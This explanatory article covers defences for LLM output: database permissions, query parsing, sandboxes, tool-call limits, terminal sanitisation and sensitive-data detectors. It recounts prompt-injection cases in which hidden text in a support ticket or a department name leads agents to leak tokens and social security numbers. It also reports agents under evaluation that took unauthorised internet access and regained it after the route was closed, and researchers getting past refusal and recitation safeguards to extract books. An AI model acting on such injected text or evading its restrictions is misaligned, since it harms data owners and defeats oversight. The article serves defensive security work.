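A read-only database account blocks every command that changes a table, however the attacker words the request. The database itself has to enforce the restriction, as TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* demonstrates. TrendAI, a security company, tested a popular PostgreSQL connector for AI agents. The connector enforced read-only access in its own code by opening a read-only transaction, but it sent the model's text to the database as one message, in which PostgreSQL accepts several commands. A hidden instruction in a support ticket made the agent begin its text with `COMMIT;`, which ended the read-only transaction. The next command copied secret access tokens into a comment that the customer could read. Datadog, a monitoring company, had disclosed the flaw in August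 2025, but a vulnerable version with more than 100,000 downloads stayed on Docker Hub, a public software library, until TrendAI reported it in January 2026.

A truly read-only account would have blocked that copying, but the agent could still have read the tokens and posted them in a reply to a customer, since posting replies was its normal job. Read-only queries can also overload the system. In one test by Wang and colleagues, an assistant tried to combine every row of one table with every row of another, each with 13.8 million rows, and stopped responding for half an hour. A read-only account therefore also needs a time limit on queries.

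**Row-level permissions** restrict which records each person can read. They work only if the database can identify the person each query runs for, and Wang and colleagues point out that many assistants connect through one shared account with broad rights. Even correct permissions leave two gaps. If a region has a single taxpayer, someone can ask for the national total with and without that region and subtract to get that taxpayer's figure. An attacker can also wait for a user who has more rights.

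In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) tested the second gap on a staff database. The assistant could read social security numbers only when a privileged user asked. The attacker hid an instruction in a department name, which anyone could read. When a privileged user asked an ordinary question that retrieved this entry, the assistant fetched the numbers and a second agent e-mailed them to the attacker. With GPT-4.1 mini, this happened about once in every four to nine questions. Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked the numbers in this set-up. The permissions worked as intended, because the privileged user was entitled to see the numbers.

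**Parsing the query** means breaking it into its grammatical parts before it runs and accepting it only if every part is on an allowlist. For example, the application could accept only a single SELECT statement that uses certain tables and functions. The functions need checking because a SELECT can call one that changes data or reads a file. The limit of one statement would have blocked the connector attack, which needed several. Searching the text for words such as DROP is much weaker, since it misses dangerous commands that nobody thought to list and rejects harmless questions that contain a listed word. A parser can also interpret an unusual query differently from the database, so the account's permissions should still be restricted.

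**A sandbox** limits the damage from model-written programs. OWASP's *4. Runtime conventional security threats* recommends running each agent in its own container or virtual machine, with network access only to the services its task requires. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, DB-GPT ran its code in a container. About 11 per cent of 150 attempts to hijack it affected the container, but none escaped it. On the three other open-source systems, between 3 and 9 per cent of attempts reached the host computer, the network or files outside the permitted workspace.

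A sandbox doesn't protect the data inside it, and a program may be able to escape through the services the sandbox can reach. OWASP cites an incident that OpenAI described in August 2026, in which agents under evaluation used an internal package service to get unauthorised internet access. They regained access after OpenAI closed that route.

**Human approval** suits actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as deleting records. The reviewer should see the exact command and how many rows it would affect, not the model's description of it. According to OWASP's *2. Input threats*, approval quickly becomes ineffective when used too often, and reviewers may lack the expertise or context to judge. For example, a sales manager who asked a question in English because they can't read SQL can't reliably evaluate a DELETE statement.

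### Tool calls by agents

An agent acts by naming a tool and supplying its arguments, for instance a refund tool with an order number and an amount. The developer can define a schema that fixes the type and permitted range of each argument, and reject any call that doesn't fit. This extends the first design from databases to other actions.

The Exchange's advice to reject shell metacharacters in arguments is useful, but avoiding the shell is safer. If the application starts a program directly and passes each argument as a separate item, a semicolon is just another character. The program may still interpret an argument that begins with a hyphen as an option, so the developer has to check for that too. If the tool then puts an argument into a web page or an address, it has to encode the argument for that destination.

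A schema checks an argument's form but not whether its value is correct. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) studied attacks on compliance documents written by models. With GPT-4o, attacks meant to break the required format succeeded 46 per cent of the time, and attacks that inserted false values succeeded every time. A format check could catch the first kind but would accept a false value in the correct format. Similarly, a valid URL can still point to a private server inside the company.

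Agents also need limits on which calls they can make during a given task. OWASP recommends checking each call outside the model, because a valid refund is still unauthorised if the agent's task was to summarise complaints. For sessions without human supervision, it also recommends a "Rule of Two", which allows an agent at most two of three abilities: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive data or systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside. The agent in the support-ticket attack had all three.

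The case for such limits applies to capable models as well as weak ones. In *INFUSE* (2026), a test of indirect prompt injection on agents, about a fifth of the attacks succeeded on average, and newer or more capable models were not consistently safer. Attacks succeeded 26 per cent of the time against GPT-5 and 8 per cent of the time against the smaller GPT-5-Nano.

### Output in a terminal

Many coding assistants print their output in a terminal, a text window for typing commands. A terminal displays most characters but treats some as instructions. The escape character (ASCII 27) starts an ANSI escape sequence. When followed by `[2J`, it clears the screen. Other sequences hide text or, in some terminals, change the clipboard. An attacker who gets such sequences into a model's answer could hide part of a command that the user is about to approve.

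Encoding works here because the output is meant for reading. HTML encoding would not help, since it does not change the escape character. The program should remove all control characters except line breaks and tabs, or replace them with a visible form such as `\x1b`. This includes a lone carriage return, which moves the cursor back to the start of the line and lets later text overwrite what was there. If the developer wants coloured output, the program can add its own colour codes after cleaning the text. Log files need the same treatment because someone may later open them in a terminal.

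### Insecure code from coding assistants

Code from a coding assistant may first run weeks later, in a product whose users never saw the conversation. OWASP warns that this code can contain flaws such as SQL injection, and that an assistant may recommend software packages that don't exist. An attacker can publish malware under the invented name for developers to install. Encoding the assistant's answer would not remove either danger, and a sandbox around the assistant protects the developer's computer but not the finished product. The code needs the same review and security testing as code written by a person, and developers should check that a suggested package is genuine before installing it.

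## Finding and blocking sensitive data in model output

The Exchange's other control, #SENSITIVE OUTPUT HANDLING, works only if a program can recognise the confidential part of a text, which is easy for some kinds of data and very hard for others.

### From two sentences to a full entry

The control's predecessor, #FILTERSENSITIVEMODELOUTPUT, was two sentences long. OWASP told developers to detect sensitive data where possible and censor it, giving a phone number as the only example. It added that developers could also instruct the model not to disclose certain data, but that prompt injection could defeat this. OWASP also described the threat more narrowly, mentioning only data from the training set and not data from the model's input.

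HITRUST, an organisation that certifies companies' information security, lists the 2024 Exchange, which contained the short version, among the sources for a requirement to filter sensitive data from generative output. The requirement's example, like the short version's, is a personal phone number.

The current entry, in OWASP's *Input threats*, applies when four conditions all hold:

1. Developers trained the model on exposure-restricted data, or the model has access to such data, for example through its prompt.
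2. The data may appear in the output.
3. The output can reach people who may not see the data, directly or through another system.
4. Misuse or manipulation of the model is a concern.

The fourth condition is odd, because the same entry names hallucination as a cause of disclosure, and the threat description includes normal use. A company that trusts all its staff could read the condition as an exemption, even though its assistant might still show one employee another's salary. Treating the first three conditions as enough is safer.

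The application should mask, block or stop output only if the detector's confidence is high enough. It logs every detection and can flag doubtful ones with an alert for later review. OWASP also recommends recitation checks, which compare the output with the training data, and using a language model to recognise indirect phrasing.

In OWASP's division of work, the model's provider can filter data that comes from training, and the company that builds an application can filter sensitive data it puts into the prompt. This makes sense because an application builder rarely has the training data, and a provider can't know which facts about a customer's business are secret.

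### One answer, three detectors

Suppose that a company's assistant gives a contractor this answer, invented for illustration:

```
Call Priya Shah on 212-555-0123 about the contract. The test server
accepts the token demo_9fK2xQ7LmV4T. Don't bother bidding against the
Leeds firm, because it will belong to us by spring.
```

The last sentence paraphrases a confidential memo about a takeover.

**Pattern matching** looks for text with a fixed form. The pattern `\d{3}-\d{3}-\d{4}` matches groups of three, three and four digits separated by hyphens, so it finds the phone number. It takes a different pattern to find the token, and a detection tool may not include one for that kind of token. *SurrogateShield* (2026), a study of ways to hide personal data from a model, counted 32 access keys in its test data, all outside the scope of Presidio, a widely used open-source detector. The takeover sentence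 has no fixed form to match.

**Named-entity recognition** uses a model trained to label the names of people, organisations and places. It would label Priya Shah as a person and Leeds as a place, but miss the number, the token and the takeover. The name is still useful because it shows whose number it is. Presidio combines named-entity recognition with pattern matching.

**A language model used as a judge** checks the whole answer for confidential information. It can usually detect a phone number or a token without a pattern to match. But the takeover sentence looks like ordinary business talk unless the judge's instructions describe the secret, which puts the secret in another prompt that the company has to protect.

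| Detector | Phone number | Access token | Paraphrased secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | Found | Found if a pattern covers this kind of token | Missed |
| Named-entity recognition | Missed, though it finds the name | Missed | Missed |
| Language model as judge | Usually found | Usually found | Sometimes found, if the judge has a description of the secret |

A detector may find a phone number that the contractor is allowed to have. If Priya Shah works in sales and her number is on the company's website, masking it is a mistake. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of 400,000 documents, tested Presidio and the detectors sold by Google, Microsoft and Amazon. None of their address and telephone detectors distinguished home details from an employer's. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a small open-weight model, uses context when masking personal data.

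### How often detectors are wrong

Recall is the share of sensitive items that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are right. In *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) measured recall and precision for Presidio, spaCy's named-entity recognition, and the small language model Qwen2.5-3B. They used 100 tidy examples and 560 messy ones with typos, abbreviations, missing punctuation or mixed languages, all containing invented personal data.

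| Tool | Precision, tidy text | Recall, tidy text | Precision, messy text | Recall, messy text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spaCy | 68% | 85% | 68% | 71% |
| Presidio | 76% | 89% | 74% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 93% | 92% | 92% | 79% |

The researchers scored each tool only on the kinds of data it fully supports, so spaCy's figures cover just names and places. Results also varied widely between kinds of data, which the averages don't show. Presidio found every US Social Security number and IP address, even in messy text, because these have rigid formats. In messy text it found 76 per cent of phone numbers, missing some with extensions, and fewer than half of place names. The language model found every phone number but only 78 per cent of people's names, compared with 95 per cent for Presidio.

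These figures overstate how well masking would work in some cases and understate it in others. The researchers counted a detection as correct if it overlapped the right passage, even when part of the data would have stayed visible. But they counted it as a miss when the language model labelled a card number as a Social Security number, although a mask would still have hidden it. The model also returned 14 replies that the software couldn't read, so a developer who uses a model as a judge has to decide what happens to an answer when the judge fails.

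Zafar and Nowaczyk recommend running all three kinds of detector together. This would reduce misses, since the tools tend to fail on different items, but the false alarms of all three would add up.

Larger language models do better on difficult cases. In *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual test, Presidio found 7 per cent of the most sensitive items, while GPT-4.1 found 74 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 77 per cent. Presidio found only 2 per cent of partial mentions and 7 per cent of disguised ones. OWASP also warns that altered or re-encoded text can pass a filter.

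Ordinary numbers cause many of the false alarms. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) found that Presidio had a precision of about 25 per cent at a recall of about 75 per cent on maths tutoring transcripts. The precision was low because Presidio mistook mathematical notation for identifiers. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) audited pattern-based detectors on the Pile, a large public collection of training text. The better of two detectors flagged about 1.28 million phone numbers, of which only an estimated 280,000 were real.

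Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when sensitive output is rare. As an illustration, take a million responses, of which one in 1,000 is sensitive, and a detector with 95 per cent recall that also raises an alarm on 1 per cent of harmless responses:

| | Sensitive responses | Harmless responses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| No alarm | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
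| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms, about 9 per cent, are right. If one response in ten were sensitive, as might happen in a personnel department, about 91 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be right. A developer therefore can't judge a detector without estimating how often the application's output is sensitive.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but usually increases misses. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, measured this trade-off for Cisco. They set each detector to raise false alarms on at most 0.1 per cent of 100,000 real chatbot conversations for each kind of data, then measured recall on synthetic test sets. On one set, Cisco's detector found 98 per cent of card numbers, NVIDIA's found 69 per cent and Fastino's found 57 per cent. In the illustration above, a 0.1 per cent false-alarm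 rate with 69 per cent recall would mean 999 false alarms instead of 9,990, but 310 misses instead of 50.

Recall also depends on what the testers count as sensitive. Cisco's detector found 92 per cent of Social Security numbers by Cisco's labels and 24 per cent by the test set's original labels, which included many numbers without any context to identify them. Cisco's definition is reasonable, but Cisco also trained its detector on that definition. Buyers should ask for the definition behind any recall figure and test the detector on their own traffic.

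### Streamed output

Like Copilot, chat applications usually display an answer while the model is still writing it. If the phone number arrives in two chunks, `212-55` and `5-0123`, neither matches the pattern, so a filter that checks each chunk separately lets the whole number through. A filter that adds the end of the previous chunk before checking the next one finds the number, but may log a successful detection even though the reader has already seen the first half.

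An earlier version of the OWASP entry had no advice on filtering streamed output. The entry now cites a report that found the same defect in four streaming systems, and recommends that the application hold text back until no match can still extend into it. The application can also wait for the end of a sentence or of the whole response. If the held text reaches its size limit while a match is still possible, the application should stop the output instead of releasing the text. OWASP suggests testing that the result is the same as filtering the whole text at once, however a developer splits the text into chunks.

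Checking for a phone number delays the output by a few characters, but checking for a paraphrased secret may delay the whole answer. A judge can't assess the takeover sentence until the model has finished it, and earlier sentences may change its meaning. An application that handles such secrets may have to give up streaming.

### Recitation checks

A recitation check searches an index of the training data for long passages of the model's output. A match can reveal that the model is repeating a memorized document, and the check needs no definition of sensitive data. The Exchange also counts copyrighted text as sensitive output, and most of the evidence on recitation concerns books and program code.

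The classic study is from 2022. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a filter that blocks exact copying while the model writes. It works on tokens in the technical sense, the words and word fragments from which a model composes text:

1. The developer goes through the training data once and records every sequence of ten tokens that occurs at least ten times.
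2. Each time the model proposes a next token, the filter checks whether that token would complete a recorded sequence.
3. If it would, the filter rules the token out and the model picks another.

The record is a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses a sequence it holds but occasionally reports a false match. For the Pile, about 800 gigabytes of text, the filter took up 1.6 gigabytes. Recording every ten-token sequence, however rare, would have taken 40.5 gigabytes.

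The researchers tested the filter on GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. It blocked every recorded sequence and made the output much less similar to the training text. But the models sometimes made a small change and then continued the passage in a form a reader would still recognise. When the researchers counted close copies as well as exact ones in unfiltered output, they found up to twice as much memorised text. They warn that their threshold for a close copy was rough and may count too many passages or too few.

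The researchers found the same weakness in GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, which had an option to block suggestions that matched public code over about 150 characters. They still got it to reproduce well-known code in a superficially altered form, and sometimes the model made small changes without being prompted to.

These models are long obsolete, but memorisation has persisted in much newer ones. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract thirteen books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book and asked it to continue, again and again. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost word for word and in the right order. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, their best runs produced these shares of the book:

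| Model | Share of the book extracted | Did the researchers have to bypass a refusal first? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table doesn't rank the models' safety. Most of their experiments on other books recovered 10 per cent or less, and they had mainly chosen books that an earlier study found another model had heavily memorised. As a control, they tried a novel published after the models' training had ended, and the attempt failed at the first step, as expected.

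Gemini had a safeguard against recitation. In early trials, it stopped returning text after a number of requests and pointed to documentation about copyrighted material, but the researchers found a way to avoid this. The study shows that safeguards in widely used products let through very long passages, some of them thousands of words. Newer models have since replaced all four that were tested, and the study can't show how well the newer ones prevent recitation.

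A model is probably less likely to recite a company's payroll file than a famous novel, because popular books appear many times in training data and repeated text is the most likely to be memorised. If the filter's index leaves out rare sequences to save space, it also leaves out most private documents, which may occur only once. A check for long passages will also miss phone numbers and passwords, because they are too short. OWASP acknowledges that recitation checks can miss short or paraphrased disclosures and cover only the data in the index.

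A recitation check also doesn't distinguish secrets from public text, so it would flag a famous speech. It is most useful to a provider that wants to avoid reproducing books and code, and to a company that has trained a model on its own confidential documents and can index all of them. It works poorly for an assistant that answers from retrieved documents, because such an assistant is supposed to quote them.

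### Giving the model less to reveal

None of these detectors reliably finds a paraphrased secret, but a model can't reveal a secret it never received, so OWASP's *General controls* starts with limiting the data. Under #DATA MINIMIZE, developers should remove fields and records the application doesn't need, on the principle that "we cannot leak what isn't there in the first place". According to OWASP, this often has little downside because AI models tend to cope with missing fields better than traditional software does. Under #SHORT RETAIN, developers should delete or anonymise data once they no longer need it.

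If developers need sensitive data for training, #OBFUSCATE TRAINING DATA recommends making it less recognisable, for example by replacing names with codes or adding random noise. OWASP warns that removing names is often insufficient, since someone's locations, times and activities may still identify them. Noise can also make the model less accurate.

An application can remove personal data from a prompt in the same way. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) calls this the simplest defence and compares detectors by the personal data they miss and the useful business terms they remove by mistake. Another method is to replace the data with realistic stand-ins. The system in *SurrogateShield* let no personal data reach the model in 1,124 test queries. Because it restores the real data before displaying the answer, it protects the data from the model's provider but not from a user who has no right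 to see it.

Access rights are the main protection for retrieved documents. OWASP advises developers to assume that any augmentation data can leak into the output, and to retrieve only what the user is allowed to see. If the contractor in the example asks about bidding, the application should search with the contractor's permissions. The results then exclude the takeover memo, so the model can't paraphrase it and no detector has to recognize the paraphrase.

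The assistant should use only documents that everyone who will see the answer may read. In a channel shared by two departments, for example, both must have access. The search also has to apply current permissions, so that someone who changes jobs loses access through the assistant as well as through the file system.

This works for retrieval but not for training, where the original access rights are lost. Documents with different access rights therefore belong in a searchable store, not in the training set. The store also needs protection. It usually holds documents as vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. OWASP cites research that recovered 50 to 70 per cent of the words from sentence vectors and up to 92 per cent of short texts exactly, so a stolen set of vectors should count as a leak of the documents.

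Access rights can't prevent every disclosure. In EchoLeak and OMNI-LEAK, the assistant retrieved data that the user was entitled to see, and an attacker had it sent elsewhere.

### The filter as a last safeguard

OWASP calls output filtering a final safeguard. Filtering is useful because it works on the finished text, regardless of how sensitive data got there. It can catch a password that reached the prompt through a wrongly set permission, or personal data that the model memorized during training.

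The argument against relying on automatic blocking is that it makes too many errors. In the illustration, it would withhold 9,990 harmless answers and still let 50 sensitive ones through. OWASP warns that false alarms can cause serious malfunctions. A hospital assistant that masks every phone number might hide the poison centre's number from someone who needs it immediately.

A filter works best with separate rules for each kind of data. Access tokens have recognisable formats and almost never belong in an answer, so the application can block them. It can also compare the output with the company's own list of live tokens, which finds exact copies with hardly any false alarms. Phone numbers are better masked individually, except those the company publishes. Names appear in so many harmless answers that the filter should usually do no more than log their presence. The log should record the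 kind of data, not the data itself.
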